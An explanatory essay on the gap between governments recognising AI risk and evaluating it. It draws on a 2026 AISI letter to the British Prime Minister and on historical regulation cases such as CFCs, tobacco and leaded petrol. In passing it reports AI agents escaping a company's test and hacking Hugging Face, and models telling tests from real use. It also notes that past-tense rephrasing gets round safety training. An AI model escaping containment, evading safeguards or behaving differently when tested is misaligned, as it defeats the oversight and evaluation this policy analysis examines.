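# How governments come to recognise and evaluate AI risk

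## What is the difference between recognising a risk and evaluating it?

On 29 November 2026 the directors of the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests the most capable AI models, wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, about the risks of systems that nobody has built yet. De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that "there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". Reuters quoted both phrases in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, published in The Straits Times.

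The directors were reporting an absence of evidence, which is different from a finding that the techniques will fail. The government already took the danger seriously. The next day Burnham told a committee of MPs that the world was nearing a tipping point. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and promised to seek an international agreement during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The government's AISI had found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months, and by February, with newer models, in under five, as ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports. The British government had therefore recognised the danger and measured part of it, but still did not know whether the remedies would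 work.

A government recognises a risk when it treats the risk as real and as its responsibility. Evaluation is a technical judgement, based on tests or other evidence, of how large the risk is and, separately, whether a particular safety measure reduces it. A government can recognise a risk for years without measuring it, and can measure it well without knowing whether anything reduces it. Outside observers can easily mistake a summit or a new law for progress on recognition and both parts of evaluation.

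### The dangers under discussion

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, sorts the dangers into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. In political debate, the usual names are misuse, loss of control and wider social harm. The two lists match fairly well, except that "malfunctions" also includes everyday unreliability, such as a chatbot inventing facts.

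Misuse means using a model for a harmful purpose, such as fraud, blackmail, manipulation, cyberattacks, or help with biological or chemical weapons. The evidence for it is uneven. Bengio and colleagues found many documented cases of AI-assisted scams but no good figures on how common they are. They also report that criminal and state-linked groups already use AI in cyber operations. The risk that AI will help people make weapons is harder to judge. In 2025, several companies released new models with extra protections because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice build a biological weapon.

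Loss of control is a less familiar idea. Bengio and colleagues define it as one or more AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, a system would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that allowed it to. The tendency depends on alignment, the degree to which a model pursues what its developers and users intend. A model can become misaligned without anyone intending it, because developers cannot fully predict what it will learn from its training. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent (a system that acts on its own towards a goal) to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

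Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others argue that AI will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch the problem in time. Bengio and colleagues judged, on evidence from before December 2025, that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities for loss of control. That judgement predates the incidents of summer 2026, in which AI agents broke out of a company's test.

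Wider social harm comes from large numbers of people using AI in ordinary ways, and the main example is its effect on jobs. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that AI could affect the tasks in around 60% of jobs in advanced economies. Studies in Denmark and the United States found no effect on overall employment, but several others found fewer young workers in the most exposed occupations. This kind of harm shows up in labour statistics and surveys, so a government can study much of it without examining the models themselves. But AI companies hold much of the information officials need about misuse and loss of control.

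### How companies make and release a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Building one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer first collects and cleans huge amounts of text, images and other data. Pre-training then takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. As the model processes the data, software adjusts its internal settings, called "weights", until the model has learned broad patterns. Post-training shapes the model's behaviour, for instance by rewarding the kinds of answer that people prefer. The developer then combines the model with other software to make a usable product. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with a chat window, filters and web access. Finally, the developer deploys the product, and monitors and updates it for as long as it lasts.

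A safety measure is anything a developer or government does to reduce harm from a model, and it can be applied at any stage. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, limit who may use it and monitor what users do. They can also adopt internal procedures, such as a rule against releasing a model with a given ability until certain protections are ready. "Safeguard" is a narrower term for a measure that stops people from misusing a model.

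Inc. Russia, a business publication that summarised the AISI letter, reports that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and that some of these models may never reach the market. A government that tests only models on sale will therefore learn about their risks late. When a company releases a model, it either keeps the weights and sells access or publishes the weights for anyone to download. If it publishes them, it cannot recall the model when a problem turns up.

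### Who does what

Ministers decide what the government treats as its business, control money and propose laws. They can take opposite positions on the same subject, and they don't need test results to do so. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reports that Burnham was calling for international guardrails, while President Donald Trump had posted in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

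In July 2026, agents from the company OpenAI escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee of the House of Commons, then wrote to the AI minister. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked how confident the government was that developers were testing their models robustly enough before deployment. This is a question about evaluation, because a minister cannot answer it by agreeing that the risk is serious. As a legislator, Onwurah can demand an answer, but she has no laboratory in which to check it.

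Testing institutes evaluate the risks. The UK's AISI, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is a research organisation inside a government department. Its American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is in the Commerce Department and receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget.

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build AI models, test them and decide when to release them. They know what data went into a model, what went wrong during development and how it performed in internal tests, but they publish only some of this. Outside evaluators, such as research groups and auditors, also test models. Bengio and colleagues note that these evaluators can notice things a company's own testers miss, though they often have less access.

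### What each achievement takes

Recognising a risk means deciding whether a danger exists and whether the government should concern itself with it. A minister can make that decision, since it mostly requires judging whom to believe. The evidence can include expert testimony, incidents and a plausible account of how the harm would happen. Professional risk managers have a similar step called risk identification. Most of the methods that Bengio and colleagues list under it (consulting experts, forecasting, working through scenarios, listing types of risk) require informed people more than access to a model. Outside observers can see recognition in speeches, summits, new committees, budgets and laws.

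People can recognise a risk well before they know how large it is. On 16 September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, and its allies wrote to the leaders of the US Senate that the most advanced AI systems clearly pose substantial catastrophic risks (ARI 2026). In the same letter, they complained that neither the public nor lawmakers have "any meaningful insight into what these models can do". The two statements are compatible, because incidents and whistleblowers can persuade a reasonable person that a danger is real without showing how large it is. But the letter is advocacy, and even a senator who accepted all of it would not know which models are dangerous or how dangerous they are.

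Measuring a risk means finding out how bad the harm could be and how likely it is. That takes specialists who can run the model, usually with its safeguards switched off and with enough tools and time to bring out its full ability. Counts of real events are also evidence if someone collects them consistently. The published numbers need careful reading. AISI's doubling time measures what models can do, but the damage also depends on who gets hold of them and how well the targets defend themselves. Burnham told MPs that November had brought more AI-assisted cyberattacks than the previous six months combined. According to ITPro, these were attacks reported to the National Cyber Security Centre, so a change in reporting habits could account for some of the rise. Reassuring results need at least as much caution. Bengio and colleagues warn that a failure to find danger in tests does not mean the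 danger is low, particularly if the testers had little access or few resources.

To show that a safety measure works, testers have to find out how much risk remains once it is in place. They compare the model with and without the measure, then try hard to defeat it. The result is most useful as a pass or fail against a standard set beforehand. Evidence that safety measures fail is easy to find. For example, researchers have shown that putting a harmful request into the past tense can get round a model's safety training. There is much less evidence that safety measures work. Bengio and colleagues found limited evidence on how well companies' risk management works in practice, and no established way to validate, before release, a developer's decision that the remaining risk is acceptable.

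The claim in the AISI letter is harder still to evaluate, because evidence about today's models would have to apply to much more capable ones. A stronger model may find a gap that a weaker one missed. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use, so good test results are less reassuring than they look.

Risk management plans and development delays are signs that a company takes a risk seriously, and they may do real good, but they don't establish that a model is safer. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models. On the day of Burnham's speech, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that his company would delay the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to strengthen its safety. Whether the model is safer after those six weeks needs a separate test.

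### Why recognition does not bring evaluation with it

Burnham spoke to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, on a Saturday. AISI's letter is dated Sunday, and on Monday Burnham warned Parliament. He had been hearing about AI since he took office in July, so the weekend hardly changed his mind, but it shows how ministers come to recognise a risk. They need to hear about it from people they trust, and a few conversations can be enough.

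Conversation does not give officials access to a model's inner workings. The companies hold the weights, the training data and the internal test results, and even AISI depends on them to a degree. According to Inc. Russia's summary, much of the data in AISI's letter came from the developers' own estimates. Developers also set their own acceptable level of risk, according to the same summary, and outsiders often cannot check whether they stay within it.

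Even with full access, a government would still need a method of evaluation and people who could apply it. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compared AI rules in the EU, the United States and China with what researchers could do at the time. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols, but for a wide range of risks no evaluation existed, and it was unclear how far to trust the evaluations that did. The Act also requires developers to notify the authorities of models whose training passes a set amount of computation, but nobody had a method for verifying that a large training run was under way. Lawmakers had recognised the risk firmly enough to legislate, but they required an evaluation that researchers could not yet perform well. Reuel and colleagues also found that governments lacked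 enough technical staff to write and enforce such rules.

Their survey is from 2024, and testing has advanced since then. But in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues still described an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how it behaves in the world. Budgets and legal powers would ease the shortage of staff and access, but they would narrow this gap only slowly, by funding research, because nobody, including the companies, has some of the knowledge needed.

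Recognition still matters. Ministers who weren't concerned about AI would be unlikely to have set up AISI, and AISI's measurements now shape what ministers say. One of the guardrails Burnham proposed is that independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing the risks, and AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. If other governments agree, the experts may get the access they need to make those checks, but they will also need a way to tell whether a safety measure works or only looks thorough.

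| | Recognising the risk | Measuring the risk | Showing that a safety measure works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Is there a danger, and is it the government's business? | How bad could the harm be, and how likely is it? | How much danger remains with the measure in place? |
| Who can answer | Ministers and legislators | Testers in institutes, companies and outside groups | Testers who can study the model with and without the measure, and attack it |
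| What it takes | Trust in a messenger | Access to models, skilled staff, a method | The same, plus a standard to pass or fail |
| Evidence that counts | Testimony, incidents, a plausible account of the harm | Test results, consistent counts of real events | Comparisons, failed attempts to defeat the measure, its record in use |
| What an outsider sees | Speeches, summits, committees, budgets, laws | Published results and trends | A finding that the measure passed or failed |

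## What does the history of other risks show about expert warnings and industry opposition?

Political scientists have long asked why governments act on some problems and ignore others for decades. They use the term "agenda-setting" for the way a problem gets decision-makers' attention. Four accounts of agenda-setting are useful here because they give different roles to experts who issue warnings and companies that dispute them.

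In the late 1970s John Kingdon conducted 247 interviews with officials, lobbyists and researchers who worked on health and transport in Washington. He concluded in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that three "streams" run through government more or less independently. The problem stream consists of conditions that people have come to regard as problems. The policy stream consists of remedies that specialists keep ready, often for years before anyone wants them. The politics stream consists of elections, public mood and organised pressure. Large changes happen when someone joins all three during a "policy window", an opportunity that passes quickly. On this account, a correct warning does not produce a large change if there is no workable remedy for the problem or if no politician gains by acting.

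Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones traced issues such as nuclear power, pesticides and smoking over much of the twentieth century in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They found that a small circle of officials and businesses usually controls a policy and maintains a favourable image of it. While the image stays favourable, new evidence changes little. Once it turns negative, opponents take the issue to the courts, a state legislature or a different committee of Congress, and the policy can change more in five years than in the previous thirty. Their theory predicts a long quiet period after a warning, followed by a burst of action out of proportion to the latest evidence.

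Thomas Birkland studied focusing events, which are sudden and visible and draw public and official attention to a problem at the same time. In *After Disaster* (1997), he compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that they changed policy most where organised groups were ready to use them. Without such a group, he would expect some hearings but little new legislation.

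Peter Haas used the term "epistemic community" for a network of specialists who share an understanding of what causes a problem and whom officials accept as authorities. He argued that officials turn to these specialists when they are unsure what to do, and that the specialists then influence what the government wants. If Haas is right, governments with such specialists inside them would be expected to act first, and agreement among the specialists would influence policy more than public alarm does.

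The accounts overlap, and with enough effort one could fit most histories to any of them. They are easier to tell apart in cases where experts agreed but governments did not act, or where a disaster did not lead to a law.

### Chlorofluorocarbons

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in the journal *Nature* that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. A single chlorine atom could destroy many ozone molecules. Their theory predicted a loss of ozone that nobody had yet observed.

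The American company DuPont owned more than half of US CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) reconstruct what it did next in *There's Money in the Air*, partly from the accounts of company officials. DuPont and other firms put $3–5 million into academic research and asked Congress to wait two or three years for the results. A DuPont spokesman warned that industries connected with CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the economy and employed 200,000 Americans. The company also promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment.

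Consumers moved faster than Congress. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would drop CFCs from its sprays, other brands followed, and Oregon banned CFC sprays. The federal government banned most uses of CFCs in spray cans in 1978, four years after the warning and over the largest producer's objections. But spray cans were also the easiest use to give up, because the technical barriers to replacing CFCs in them were low, as Falkner (2005) points out in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*.

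Progress then stopped, as all three of Kingdon's streams dried up at the same time. In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to extend the rules to other uses, and producers and users formed an alliance to oppose this. Maxwell and Briscoe think the alliance was hardly needed, because the public had lost interest once the spray cans were gone. The National Academy of Sciences, which had predicted 16% ozone depletion, lowered its estimate to 2–4% in 1982 and 1983. The Reagan administration had little desire for more regulation. DuPont, which by Falkner's account had spent some $70 million looking for substitutes in the later 1970s, stopped funding the search.

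In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Researchers had expected a slow decline, and they disagreed about whether industrial chlorine or some natural process had caused the hole. Politicians acted before researchers had settled the question. Lee Thomas, the head of the EPA, said in 1986 that society could no longer risk experimenting with the atmosphere. That September DuPont announced its support for international limits. In September 1987, thirteen years after Molina and Rowland's paper, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production by 2000. In 1990 they agreed in London to end it by the same date.

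Scientists can show that the protocol worked. They measure CFCs in the air directly, and the amounts have fallen about as fast as they expected, while the Antarctic ozone hole has stopped growing. But the proof took decades. INSEAD's business-school case *DuPont's Choice* (2026) places the documented healing of the ozone layer thirty years after DuPont decided in 1988 to stop making CFCs. The officials who signed the protocol in 1987 could not have had that evidence, but they had chosen a remedy whose effects scientists would be able to measure.

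### Did DuPont's change of position cause the treaty?

DuPont backed limits a year before the treaty, so its support may have helped to bring the treaty about. But by then the company had reason to expect regulation. EPA officials were saying publicly that only an immediate 85% cut would stop chlorine from building up. Maxwell and Briscoe report that Joe Steed, the environmental manager of DuPont's CFC division, and the director of the industry alliance both thought strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. A company that expects strict rules at home may well prefer a treaty, which binds its foreign rivals too. After the US banned CFCs in spray cans, European producers kept selling them for that use, and US manufacturers lost an estimated 20% of the global market as a result of the ban.

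DuPont also had a financial reason to support regulation. CFC prices had not risen in real terms for more than a decade. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few other firms had the skill to make them. Customers would not pay that much while they could still buy CFCs, so the market for substitutes depended on governments ending CFC sales. *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995* (Smith, 1998) dates the expiry of DuPont's CFC patents to the 1940s, so expiring patents are a poor explanation for its 1986 decision, although some observers have suggested that it gave up CFCs for this reason.

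DuPont wanted the treaty to cap CFC production, but governments agreed to halve it. They reached agreement even though the French producer Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations. DuPont's support mattered most to the argument about feasibility, because once the industry had conceded that it could develop substitutes within five years, it was much harder to claim that the world could not do without CFCs. Most likely, the threat of American regulation led DuPont to support a treaty, and its support then made a stronger treaty easier to reach.

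Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, concluded from more than thirty-five interviews that atmospheric scientists and their allies in government had influenced both the United States and DuPont, and through them other countries and firms. The work of DuPont's own scientists supports this. In 1986 Steed and Mack McFarland, an atmospheric scientist at the company, ran the models themselves and found that growing production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. Two years later McFarland was the only industry member of an international panel which reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Within a week of the report, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The managers may have listened because the findings now suited their business plan, and Maxwell and Briscoe believe the company had in effect made its choice in 1986. Either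 way, the experts helped to reduce the industry's opposition, so expert agreement and industry opposition were not independent in this case.

DuPont's support also influenced which remedy governments chose. DuPont and other firms promoted HCFCs, which are chemically similar to CFCs and damage ozone less, but still damage it. Multinational Monitor (1990) accused DuPont of saving a multi-billion-dollar market by renaming a product, and Greenpeace complained in *Du Pont* that the treaty protected the industry's profits by allowing HCFCs until 2040. These are hostile sources, but Falkner also finds that officials largely ignored early warnings about the substitutes because they wanted the products on the market quickly. He adds that American and European positions on HCFCs diverged after 1987 as DuPont and its British rival ICI backed different products.

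DuPont's predictions about cost were unreliable too. According to the Cry Wolf Project, a site that collects industry warnings about regulation, the company testified in January 1990 that moving the phase-out to mid-1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption". In 1991 its executives encouraged the EPA to speed up the timetable, and President George Bush then set the deadline at the end of 1995.

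### Tobacco and leaded petrol

In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill in Britain, and Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham in the United States, published studies that linked smoking to lung cancer. The American tobacco companies replied in January 1954 with a newspaper advertisement that disputed the evidence and promised more research. By 1964 both the Royal College of Physicians in London and the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. In 1965, fifteen years after the first studies, Congress required a warning on cigarette packets, but the same law stopped the states from requiring stronger ones. Federal regulators did not get authority over the cigarettes themselves until 2009.

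For most of that time, the experts agreed, and the industry resisted with help from legislators from tobacco-growing states. This history fits poorly with a strong reading of Haas. It fits Baumgartner and Jones's account better, since policy changed as smoking lost its favourable image and its opponents turned to other venues, particularly state governments and the courts.

Smoking fell from about 42% of American adults in 1965 to under 12% in 2022, and lung cancer deaths eventually fell too. Taxes, advertising bans, smoke-free laws and public knowledge all changed over the same years, so it is hard to say how much any one of them achieved. But one remedy, low-tar cigarettes, failed. For more than thirty years from the late 1960s, the Federal Trade Commission published tar levels measured by a smoking machine, and companies sold low-tar brands that scored well on the test. The results were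 a poor guide to smokers' risk, because people drew harder than the machine did and covered the tiny ventilation holes with their fingers. In 2001 the National Cancer Institute reviewed fifty years of changes in cigarette design and found no evidence that they had benefited public health.

Leaded petrol took longer still. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. General Motors and Standard Oil sold the additive through a joint company called Ethyl, a name that Multinational Monitor says they chose to avoid mentioning lead. In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil site in New Jersey died of lead poisoning. Ethyl suspended sales, and in May 1925 the Surgeon General called a conference. There, the physiologist Yandell Henderson and the physician Alice Hamilton warned that exhaust fumes would endanger the public.

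The Surgeon General then appointed a committee, which had about seven months to study a poison that accumulates over years. It found no good grounds for a ban and recommended further research. The industry, rather than the government, paid for that research, and its scientists dominated the subject for the next four decades.

The EPA ordered the first cuts to lead in petrol in 1973, forty-eight years after the conference. Lead producers sued and lost. By then the car makers no longer supported them, because they planned to meet new exhaust limits with catalytic converters, which lead ruins. Even General Motors, which had helped to bring leaded petrol to market, now needed it withdrawn. As with CFCs, part of the industry now had a commercial reason to want the rule.

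In a national health survey of Americans between 1976 and 1980, average blood lead levels fell by about 37%, closely tracking the amount of lead that refiners were adding to petrol.

### Derivatives, the year 2000 and recombinant DNA

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a bundle of mortgages. In May 1998 Brooksley Born, who headed the US futures regulator, published a paper asking whether the privately traded part of this market needed new rules. The Treasury secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission objected the same day, and the dealers' trade association also opposed her. Four months later the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which held enormous positions in derivatives, nearly collapsed, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York organised a rescue by its creditors. In October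 Congress temporarily barred Born's agency from making new rules for these contracts, and in 2000 it passed a law that removed most of them from the agency's authority. Congress reversed course in July 2010, twelve years after Born's paper and two years after the financial crisis.

A scare is not always enough to make a government act, as the events of October 1998 showed. Birkland's theory can explain this, since hardly any organised group outside Born's agency was pressing for rules when the fund failed. The experts were also divided, and the more senior ones opposed her. Regulators can count how many contracts now pass through clearing houses under the 2010 law, but they cannot tell from this how the system will behave in the next crisis. Nor can anyone show that Born's rules would have prevented the last crisis, which had several other causes.

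The year 2000 problem arose because programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so a computer might read "00" as 1900. The computer scientist Robert Bemer wrote about it in 1971, but few people paid attention. A 1993 article by the consultant Peter de Jager did reach managers. In February 1998 President Bill Clinton ordered federal agencies to make sure their critical systems would keep working, and bank supervisors set deadlines for banks. No industry organised against the repairs, and the software business earned a good deal from them. Estimates of the worldwide cost start at around $300 billion.

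Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people have argued ever since about whether the repairs were the reason. Countries that had done much less, such as Italy and Russia, also had few failures, which suggests that some of the money was wasted. But those countries relied less on computers, and they used software that foreign suppliers had already fixed. Every country that depended heavily on computers made repairs, so there is no example of what would have happened to such a country without them.

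Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In a July 1974 letter, Paul Berg and ten other researchers called for a pause in some experiments because they feared creating a dangerous microbe. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on precautions, including physical barriers and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health made these precautions a condition of its funding in June 1976, less than two years after the call for a pause. Some scientists objected, including James Watson, who had signed Berg's letter. Companies mostly did not object, because the biotechnology industry hardly existed. Genentech, one of the first biotechnology firms, was founded in 1976.

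No epidemic followed, though that doesn't show that the precautions prevented one. Later experiments suggested that the hazard was smaller than Berg's group had feared. When researchers put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and gave them to mice, the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. The Institutes began relaxing the rules at the end of the 1970s. Scientists could test one of the precautions directly by checking whether the weakened bacteria died outside the laboratory.

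### What the cases have in common

The table sorts the cases by how much experts agreed and whether an industry organised against action. Each figure is the time from the first prominent warning to the first binding rule, except for CFCs after 1986, where the count starts when DuPont changed its position.

| | An industry organised against action | Little organised opposition |
|---|---|---|
| **Experts largely agreed** | Tobacco: 15 years to a warning label | Year 2000 problem: 5 years; CFCs after 1986: 1 year to the treaty |
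| **Experts were divided** | Leaded petrol: 48 years; derivatives: 12 years; CFCs before 1986: 4 years to the ban on spray cans, then no new limits | Recombinant DNA: 2 years |

This evidence suggests that industry opposition explains the delays better than disagreement among experts. Rules for recombinant DNA took two years, even though scientists were still arguing about the size of the danger, while rules for tobacco took much longer after scientists had agreed about the harm. The ban on spray cans is an exception, where companies could easily switch to alternatives.

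That exception weakens the conclusion. Opposition fades when a substitute appears, as it did with CFCs and leaded petrol, but a substitute also makes the rule cheaper for everyone else. The table cannot show which of these effects leads governments to act. Governments may act when a rule is cheap, and industry opposition may mainly be a sign that it is expensive.

The table also covers only six cases, which people remember because they already seem to hold a lesson. A selection that included the drug thalidomide or the Boeing 737 MAX airliner might show a different pattern. Five of the six warnings concerned a danger that proved real, so the table shows almost nothing about false alarms. The number of years in each case also depends heavily on the dates chosen. Counting from Bemer's article gives twenty-seven years for the year 2000 problem instead of five, and counting to federal authority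 over cigarettes gives fifty-nine for tobacco. The labels are open to dispute as well. In 1987 scientists agreed that CFCs would deplete ozone in the long run but not on what had caused the ozone hole, so CFCs after 1986 could just as well go in the bottom row.

We can learn very little from the speed of a government's response about whether anyone could later judge the remedy. Governments acted quickly on recombinant DNA and the year 2000 problem, and nobody can show how much harm they prevented. They acted far too slowly on leaded petrol, but the benefit was visible in blood samples within a few years. Whether a remedy can be judged depends on the kind of harm. Scientists can measure lead in blood and chlorine in the stratosphere before and after a rule, but they have nothing to measure when the harm is a disaster that might never have happened, and much of the argument about advanced AI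 concerns disasters of that kind.

### The MIRI study of 2013

In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that regards advanced AI as a grave danger, tried to predict from history how leaders would respond to it. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* summarises research it had asked Jonah Sinick to do on how policy-makers handled earlier risks. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work.

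Sinick and MIRI listed six features of AGI that a useful historical case should share. The threat arrives at a somewhat unpredictable time, and the world has little experience of it. Dealing with it takes difficult coordination between countries and a lot of careful work in advance. Policy-makers have strong personal reasons to solve the problem, and failure would be a global disaster. They then compared several past risks with this list.

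Most of the cases were poor matches for AGI. MIRI judged that little can be learned about AGI from climate change, because its harms fall mainly on poor people in poor countries rather than on those who make policy. Solar storms were too small a risk. Even the highest estimate of their damage to satellites and power grids, $30 billion a year, comes to $1.5 trillion over fifty years, while Americans alone lost about $13 trillion in the 2008 crisis. Smallpox was not a surprise, because it had been killing people for millennia before anyone set out to eradicate it.

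The financial crisis was the closest match, and Sinick called it "a small but significant challenge" to the view that policy-makers will deal with AI successfully. The crisis hurt many people, including powerful ones, who still failed to foresee and prevent it. He gave two reasons for this failure that might also apply to AI. Senior officials were overconfident and neglected unlikely disasters, as when Lawrence Summers and others ignored Born's warnings. Some risks also fell outside every agency's remit, so each agency could assume that another was responsible for them.

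MIRI published its findings after only a few cases and said it could not yet draw confident conclusions. Sinick's account of the financial crisis came from one book, by the economist Alan Blinder, who lists derivatives as only one of seven main causes. His notes on CFCs covered the first hundred pages of another book. He thought CFCs might be an example of policy-makers solving a global risk surprisingly quickly, but said the case needed more study. MIRI had a stake in the answer, since a gloomy finding would make its own work look more necessary. However, it committed in advance to publishing its whole email exchange with Sinick, which made it harder to leave out awkward results.

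The six features do not include whether a powerful industry stands to lose from action or whether a substitute exists, yet these best distinguish the quick responses from the slow ones in the cases above. The list also assumes that leaders have a strong personal incentive to deal with AGI, which is true only of leaders who already believe in the danger. Sinick recognised this difficulty, noting that people who think the risk is small may expect someone else to take care of it.

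### The argument about elites

Around the same time, Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, collected opinions on whether the world's elites would handle AI well. His own answer in *Elites and AI* was "probably not". He warned that the opinions were not representative of any particular group, and most of the people in the collection belonged to the same small circle.

Sinick was among the optimists, despite what he had written about the financial crisis. He pointed out that countries had built more than 10,000 nuclear weapons and used only two. He also expected information about AI's dangers to spread, and thought that a catastrophe would threaten even people who did not care about the distant future. Paul Christiano was also optimistic, because he expected problems of control to grow gradually. He thought developers would meet each hard problem after a slightly easier one with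 slightly lower stakes, and would have a commercial reason to solve it, since a system that nobody can control has little use.

The economist James Miller thought that incentives pointed the other way. Two rival countries might both prefer to go slowly, yet each would be tempted to hurry in case the other did. Investors who believed that failure would end the world could ignore that outcome when deciding whether to fund a company, because they would have no money left to lose. Robin Hanson, also an economist, replied that Miller's assumptions were extreme and unlikely. The cryptographer Wei Dai feared that elites would respond to the risk only at the last minute, when governments could fully recognise it and still be too late to find a remedy.

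Both camps appealed to the history of nuclear weapons. In *A Parable of Elites and Takeoffs*, the writer Gwern told the story of the atomic bomb as if it were a future technology. The danger was obvious, since two cities lay in ruins and physicists agreed on what the weapons would do. The United States also seemed to have a decade or more before its rival caught up. The mathematician John von Neumann proposed an ultimatum under which the Soviet Union would accept inspections or face destruction. American leaders did not follow his plan and, in Gwern's telling, did nothing else that mattered. The Soviet Union then built a bomb in half the expected time. Gwern argued that if politicians failed in this case, they would probably fail in a harder one, where the danger was less obvious and the technology more useful.

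Readers objected that von Neumann's plan was terrible because the United States would have had to inspect every possible rival, enforce its demands by war and keep doing so indefinitely. One argued that if leaders rejected the plan out of inertia, the inertia led to a good outcome. Gwern answered that surviving the Cold War does not show that it was safe, any more than winning the lottery shows that tickets are a good investment. This is a fair reply, and it counts equally against Sinick's point about the two bombs.

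But the dispute was mostly about whether a particular remedy, von Neumann's ultimatum, would have worked. Nobody in 1946 could have tested it before using it, and historians cannot test it now. American leaders did recognise the danger. In 1946 Congress put atomic energy under civilian control, and the government proposed international control at the United Nations, but the Soviet Union rejected the proposal. Gwern treated the failure to find a good remedy as a failure to take the risk seriously.

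By December 2014 Muehlhauser was less definite. In *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2014), he wondered whether AI risk research was where CFC research had been in 1980, with a manageable solution close at hand, or where climate research had been in 1975, when a few scientists had only begun to make the case. He meant the CFC comparison to be the hopeful one, but in 1980 work on CFCs was about to stall. Over the next five years the official estimates of ozone loss fell, the public lost interest, and DuPont stopped paying for research into the substitutes that the world would later need.

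## How do expert warnings about AI reach governments, and when are they believed?

In 2014, when Muehlhauser compared AI with CFCs, few heads of government had heard the argument that AI might escape human control. In 2023, leaders heard it from people who had built the technology, and some acted within weeks. The warnings came through open letters, private meetings, government-commissioned scientific reviews, and statements by company employees.

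### Letters and meetings in 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on dangers from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If they refused, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two eminent AI researchers, and Elon Musk, who announced his own AI company that July. No major laboratory announced a pause and no government imposed one. But in April twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act replied that they shared some of the concerns and called for a world summit on AI.

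On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement. The signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely. The statement proposed no remedy, so people who disagreed about remedies could sign it. Rishi Sunak, then the British Prime Minister, said the next day that his government was looking at the matter very carefully.

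Sunak had already heard the argument in person on 24 May, when he met the heads of the same three companies in Downing Street. Afterwards they listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. In March his government had proposed to leave AI to existing regulators, without a new law, and in April it had announced a £100 million taskforce, mainly to help Britain build and adopt AI models. On 7 June Sunak announced an international summit on AI safety. Later that month the government appointed Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce. Hogarth, a technology investor, had just published an essay calling for a slower race towards "God-like AI". The taskforce, renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, recruited researchers to test the most capable models.

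The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The taskforce then became the AI Safety Institute, today's AISI.

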